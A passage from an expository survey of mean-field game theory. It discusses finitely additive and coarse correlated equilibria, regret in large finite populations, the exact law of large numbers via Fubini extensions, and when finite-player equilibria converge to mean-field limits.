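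The drawback is that individual strategies may no longer determine payoffs. In a game studied by Abraham Wald, two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins. Suppose both use a finitely additive probability that gives every finite set probability 0. Whatever number either player names, the other names a larger one with probability 1, so the winner depends on the order in which their choices are averaged. Khan and colleagues include in the equilibrium a joint probability over all the players' actions, which determines the payoffs. This joint probability must be consistent with the players choosing independently, but many joint probabilities meet that condition.

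Khan and colleagues also study equilibria that are limits of equilibria of finite games, which removes some of this freedom. The limit can still depend on the finite approximation. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe's zero-sum game has no approximate equilibria in ordinary mixed strategies for small enough errors. In its finite versions, the first player's equilibrium payoff is 0.4 if both players have the same action set, but 1/3 if the second player can get closer to one half from below than the first can. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game with a continuum of actions is not fully specified until one says which finite games it represents.

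Khan and colleagues regard the information that ordinary limits lose as central to the equilibrium problem for infinite populations. Their theorem applies to such populations, but it does not guarantee the consistency condition of a mean-field game. Suppose the players in the crowd-avoidance game are the positive integers, and a finitely additive probability that gives every finite set weight 0 defines the share going left. The joint probability has to make choices independent only within finite groups. For every finite group, there is a profile in which that group goes left and everyone else goes right. This is enough for a joint probability to exist under which each player goes left with probability 1 while the share going left is 0 with probability 1. It satisfies their definition of an equilibrium because every player expects the left side to be empty. In a mean-field equilibrium, if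 every player goes left, the share going left must be 1.

### Recommendations from a mediator

Another way to weaken the equilibrium concept is to let players coordinate through a mediator. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a strategy for each player from a publicly known distribution. Players must decide whether to follow the strategy drawn for them before they see it, and those who decline learn nothing about the draw. The distribution is an equilibrium if every player prefers to commit to following the mediator when the others do.

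*Coarse correlated equilibria for continuous time mean field games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Fischer, 2024) defines a mean-field coarse correlated equilibrium as a random recommendation together with a random population path μ. Committing to the recommendation before it is drawn must be at least as good for the player as any other strategy chosen before the draw. At each time, the value of μ must equal the distribution of the player's state given the whole path μ.

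Such a solution can exist where a mean-field equilibrium does not. Lacker's game with T = 1, no noise and everyone starting at 1 is an example. The mediator tosses a coin and tells everyone to move at speed 1 or everyone to move at speed −1. The population finishes at 2 or at 0, and the target is 4 or 0 respectively. Each player's cost is 1 + (2 − 4)² = 5 in the first case and 1 + 0 = 1 in the second, or 3 on average. A player who declines must choose a speed without knowing the target. The best choice is 1/2, with an average cost of 4.5, so everyone commits. Campi and colleagues mention the same phenomenon in a class of games with singular controls.

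The existence proof follows an idea that Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler introduced for static games. A designer and a critic play a zero-sum game. The designer chooses a joint distribution of recommendations and population paths that satisfies the consistency condition, and the critic chooses a deviation. The designer receives the cost of deviating minus the cost of committing. Against any one deviation, even a mixed one, the designer can secure 0 by having the whole population use it, because deviating and committing are then the same. A minimax theorem allows the order of moves to be reversed, so a single design secures at least 0 against every deviation.

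This argument does not require a best-response map. The designer's set is convex because the consistency condition is linear in the joint distribution. Campi and colleagues still assume a compact action set, locally Lipschitz costs and a convexity condition, so their theorem does not cover Lacker's game or the two-state game.

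## What a mixed equilibrium says about a finite population

In the mixed equilibrium of the crowd-avoidance game, half the population goes left. This can happen because each person tosses a fair coin, or because half the people always go left and the rest always go right. The two cases are equivalent in a mean-field game, which depends only on shares, but they differ in a finite population. If 10,001 people have fixed habits, 5,000 can go left and 5,001 right every day. If they toss coins, the number going left changes from day to day and typically differs from half by about 50.

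Coin tossing is also an equilibrium of the finite game, because both sides have the same expected payoff when everyone else tosses a fair coin. After the tosses, however, one side is usually busier, and the people on it would have done better on the other side. When people follow fixed habits instead, nobody would have done better by switching sides.

### Regret with 10,000 other players

Suppose a player chooses one of two sides while n others each choose by tossing a fair coin, and the player's payoff is minus the share of the others on the same side. Let D be the gap between the shares of the others on the two sides. The player could gain D by switching from the busier side, but could not gain by switching from the quieter one.

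The number of heads minus the number of tails has mean 0 and standard deviation √n, and is close to normally distributed when n is large. Its average absolute value is therefore about √(2n/π), and dividing by n gives an expected gap of about √(2/(πn)).

| Other players | Expected gap | Size of gap with 5% chance of a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

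With 10,000 others, the expected gap is about 0.008, compared with a gain of 1 from switching if everyone went the same way. With a hundred times as many players, the expected gap is ten times smaller. The actual gap is almost never exactly 0, since the chance of an even split among 10,000 coins is also about 0.008. The average player loses much less than the gap, because the quieter side gains part of what the busier side loses. Coin tossing raises the average cost by only about 0.00005 compared with an even split.

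As the population grows, the probability of a large gap falls much faster than the expected gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that D is at least ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is less than 1 in 100,000. Kalai (2002), in *Large Robust Games*, proves a general result of this kind for games with finitely many actions, in which players choose independently and payoffs vary continuously with the proportions of the others' choices. In these games, the probability that any player, after seeing everyone else's choices, could gain more than a fixed amount by switching falls exponentially with the number of players.

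The payoff must vary continuously with the share of players on each side. If players on the busier side received −1 and those on the quieter side 0, however small the difference in numbers, roughly half the players could usually have gained 1 by switching sides, even in a population of a million.

Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, consider people who decide during a pandemic whether to stay at home or go out. Staying at home gives a payoff of h, and going out gives 1 minus the share of others who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 1 − h, which is 0.6 when h is 0.4. With two players, someone who stays at home and then learns that the other did too would gain 0.6 by going out. With 10,000 others, the share who are out is so close to 0.6 that the payoffs from the two choices typically differ by about 0.004. News reports about the number of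 people outside would therefore give almost nobody a strong reason to change plans.

Kalai shows that such equilibria also remain approximate equilibria if players move one after another, leak information or revise their choices. In one example, players choose between two computers, each equally likely to be a player's favourite. A player receives 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of other players who make the same choice. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose their favourite. This equilibrium fails if there are only two players and they move in turn, because when the second sees the first choose the computer the second likes less, matching gives 0.9 and the favourite gives only 0.1. In a large population, about half the players end up on each computer whatever one person does, so choosing the favourite remains nearly optimal.

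### A continuum of independent coin tosses

In the limit, the gap between the two sides should be exactly 0. To prove this for a continuum of players, let ω be the outcome of all the tosses, and let X_t(ω) be 1 if player t gets heads and −1 if tails. The tosses are independent, so the average of X_s X_t is 0 for any two different players s and t.

Suppose first that X is measurable on the usual product space of players and outcomes. For any set B of players, the mean square of the integral of X_t over B is

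∫_B ∫_B E[X_s X_t] ds dt = 0,

so heads and tails balance exactly within B. The integral of X over every rectangle, consisting of a set of players and a set of outcomes, is therefore 0. In the usual product space, a function with this property is 0 almost everywhere. But X only takes the values 1 and −1, so it cannot be measurable.

In *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games*, Khan and colleagues state the general result that if a family of independent random actions is measurable on the usual product space, almost every player's action is constant. Besides the shortage of measurable sets in the Lebesgue interval, they point to the problem that events in the usual product space for infinitely many tosses depend on only countably many players, so "at least 60 per cent of players get heads" is not an event.

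*The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension* (Sun, 2006) resolves the problem by enlarging the family of measurable sets of pairs (t, ω). A Fubini extension is a probability space that contains the usual product space and still allows integration over players and outcomes in either order. A function's integrals over rectangles no longer determine it, so X can have integral 0 over every rectangle without being 0. The mean-square calculation remains valid, so heads and tails still balance within every measurable set of players.

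This is an instance of the exact law of large numbers, which requires only that, for almost every player s, the action of s is independent of the action of t for almost every t. With probability 1, the distribution of realised actions across the population then equals the average of the players' individual distributions. For example, if each player goes left with probability 0.3, exactly 30 per cent of the population goes left.

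A Fubini extension is rich if it supports a continuum of independent draws, each uniform on [0, 1]. A rich extension exists exactly when the space of players is saturated, so the spaces on which players can replace randomisation with fixed choices are also those that support independent randomisation. Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, extend the Lebesgue interval to such a space.

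The exact law of large numbers matters only when a model includes the individual players. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (2016) uses it for a continuum of agents with private signals. *A Mean Field Game of Sequential Testing* (2024) gives a conditional version for players whose draws are independent given some common information.

### Two theorems about randomised play

The profiles in earlier sections assign each player a probability distribution over actions. Khan and colleagues call these randomised profiles, and use "mixed profile" for a function g(t, ω) that gives the action player t takes when the outcome is ω, with the players' actions independent in the sense above. The player space is saturated, and g is measurable on a rich Fubini extension.

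Their first theorem shows that recording only each player's distribution turns every mixed equilibrium into an equilibrium in randomised profiles, and that every equilibrium in randomised profiles arises this way. A rich extension contains independent draws with any prescribed distributions, provided the distributions vary measurably across players. By the exact law of large numbers, the realised population distribution is the same in both descriptions, so each player faces the same problem. With finitely many players, the correspondence is trivial.

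Their second theorem shows that a mixed profile is an equilibrium if and only if, with probability 1, the realised actions form a pure equilibrium. Almost no player would therefore want to change their action, even after seeing what everybody did.

To see why, start from a mixed equilibrium. By the exact law, the realised distribution equals a fixed distribution ξ with probability 1, so players face no uncertainty about the population. For almost every player, the realised action is therefore optimal against ξ with probability 1. The Fubini property lets us swap "almost every player" and "with probability 1", so with probability 1 the realised actions of almost all players are optimal against ξ. The converse follows by reversing the steps.

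In an example from Khan and colleagues, players decide whether to attack a regime, which falls if the share attacking is at least θ. The payoff from attacking is a positive multiple of the difference between the share attacking and θ, and the payoff from staying out is 0. If θ = 0.3, everyone attacking with probability 0.3 is an equilibrium. With probability 1, exactly 30 per cent then attack, both choices have a payoff of 0, and nobody regrets their choice.

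Khan and colleagues quote Ehud Kalai, who calls such an equilibrium a "self-purifying device". The previous method of purification had to construct a division of the players, but here the independent draws produce one.

In a finite game, the second theorem can hold only approximately. Khan and colleagues consider a sequence of growing games whose payoff functions do not become ever more extreme, with strategies that are approximately independent and approximately in equilibrium. For any ε > 0, once the population is large enough, with probability above 1 − ε at least a share 1 − ε of the players could gain no more than ε by changing their action. The approximate converse is false. Edward Cartwright and Myrna Wooders found strategies that leave little regret after play but are not an approximate equilibrium.

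### Approximate equilibria of dynamic games

In a dynamic game, one can also ask how much a player could gain by planning a different strategy in advance. Doncel and colleagues answer this for their games with finitely many states, under the assumptions of their existence theorem. They first consider local strategies, which depend only on time and the player's own state.

Let V(π′, π) be the cost of a player who uses π′ when everyone else uses π in the mean-field game, and let V^N(π′, π) be the same cost with N players. As N grows, V^N converges to V uniformly over all pairs of local strategies, so for large N they differ by at most ε/2. If π is a mean-field equilibrium, then for every local strategy π′,

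V^N(π, π) ≤ V(π, π) + ε/2 ≤ V(π′, π) + ε/2 ≤ V^N(π′, π) + ε.

So if all N players use π, nobody can lower their cost by more than ε with another local strategy.

The second half of the theorem goes from finite games to the limit. Given an approximate equilibrium in local strategies for each N, with errors that tend to 0, every subsequence of these strategies has a further subsequence that converges weakly to a mean-field equilibrium. This holds because the set of strategies is weakly compact and V is continuous.

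### Cooperation that disappears in the limit

The second half fails if players can respond to the current population distribution. Doncel and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time. A player's state is C (cooperate) or D (defect), and opportunities to change state arrive at rate 1 for each player. If m_C and m_D are the shares of players in the two states, the cost per unit of time is m_C + 3m_D for a cooperator and 2m_D for a defector. A defector's cost is always lower by m_C + m_D = 1, so in the only mean-field equilibrium everyone chooses D.

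Now suppose each of N players chooses C as long as everybody is cooperating and D otherwise. Doncel and colleagues call this tit-for-tat, although it is harsher than the usual version because one defection leads the whole population to defect.

If everyone starts by cooperating and continues to do so, each player's discounted cost is 1/β, where β is the discount rate. If one player defects, the others follow, and the share of defectors grows roughly as 1 − e^(−t). From then on, the defector's cost is at least about

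∫₀^∞ 2(1 − e^(−t)) e^(−βt) dt = 2/(β(β + 1)),

which exceeds 1/β when β < 1. With β = 0.5, cooperating costs 2 and defecting costs about 2.67. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for every sufficiently large finite N.

In the mean-field game, one defector does not change the population distribution, so m_C remains 1 and nobody retaliates. The defector's cost is 0 from then on, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the N-player game, the threat of retaliation depends on every player noticing a change of 1/N in m_C, however large N is. It also relies on a strategy that is discontinuous at m_C = 1, and Doncel and colleagues point out that continuity in the population distribution is critical for convergence.

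The equilibrium cost does not converge either. In the finite game with cooperation, each player's cost is 1 per unit of time, but in the mean-field equilibrium it approaches 2. Mean-field equilibria therefore approximate some equilibria of the finite game but can miss others in which everyone is better off.

This threat fails if the game ends at a known time. Nobody has a reason to cooperate at the end, so the threat of defection cannot deter anyone just before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. Doncel and colleagues restore cooperation by adding a third action, "punish", chosen so that the population is stable both when everyone defects and when everyone punishes. Players cooperate at first and defect later, but everyone punishes if somebody defects too early. This is an equilibrium when there are many players and the game lasts long enough.

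The same problem affects repeated games in discrete time. Under the folk theorem, a standard result on these games, sufficiently patient players have many equilibria that are better for everyone than repeating the one-shot equilibrium. Those that rely on retaliation against a single player do not survive in the mean-field limit. Doncel and colleagues expect convergence in games where players have incomplete information, but leave open which strategies guarantee it.

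### Small gains for every player

Most approximation results bound the average gain from deviating. Huang, Malhamé and Caines showed in 2006 that this average is of order 1/√n with n players. However, an average gain of 0.01 can mean that one player in a hundred gains 1 and the others gain nothing. Djete and Touzi prove the stronger result that the gain tends to 0 uniformly over players and their initial states.

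In the one-period model, each player's next state depends on the player's initial state, action and random shock, and on the distribution of everyone's initial states, actions and next states. All n players use the mean-field equilibrium strategy, with independent random draws. A player who deviates may base the new action on everyone's initial states and random draws, so the result covers deviations that use far more information than a local strategy does.

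How uniform the bound is depends on how strongly one extreme player can affect the population distribution. If 10,000 players respond to the average state, a player who starts at 10,000 shifts that average by 1, but a player who starts at 100 shifts it by only 0.01. Djete and Touzi therefore distinguish two cases:

- **Dependence through the p-Wasserstein distance, with p at least 1:** the largest gain tends to 0 over all players whose initial states lie within n^δ of the origin, for any δ < 1/p. This region grows with n and eventually contains any given initial state.
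- **Dependence through a distance that counts every movement of more than 1 as a movement of 1:** one player can then change the population distribution by at most 1/n, and the largest gain tends to 0 over all initial states.

In both cases, the next state must be Lipschitz continuous in the population distribution with a constant below 1. Players' next states depend on one another within the same period, and this condition keeps the feedback from growing without limit. The constant may vary with the player's state, action and shock, but must not be too close to 1 too often. The criterion must be continuous in the distribution of the player's outcome, and the observed distribution of initial states and actions must converge to the one in the mean-field equilibrium. Independent initial states with enough finite moments satisfy this last condition.

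Djete and Touzi prove the same two conclusions for their continuous-time model. In addition to the convexity and concavity assumptions of their existence theorem, they assume that the drift is bounded and Lipschitz continuous in the state and the population distribution, and that the criterion is bounded and continuous. Neither theorem gives a rate, so we cannot determine from them how many players are needed for a given accuracy.
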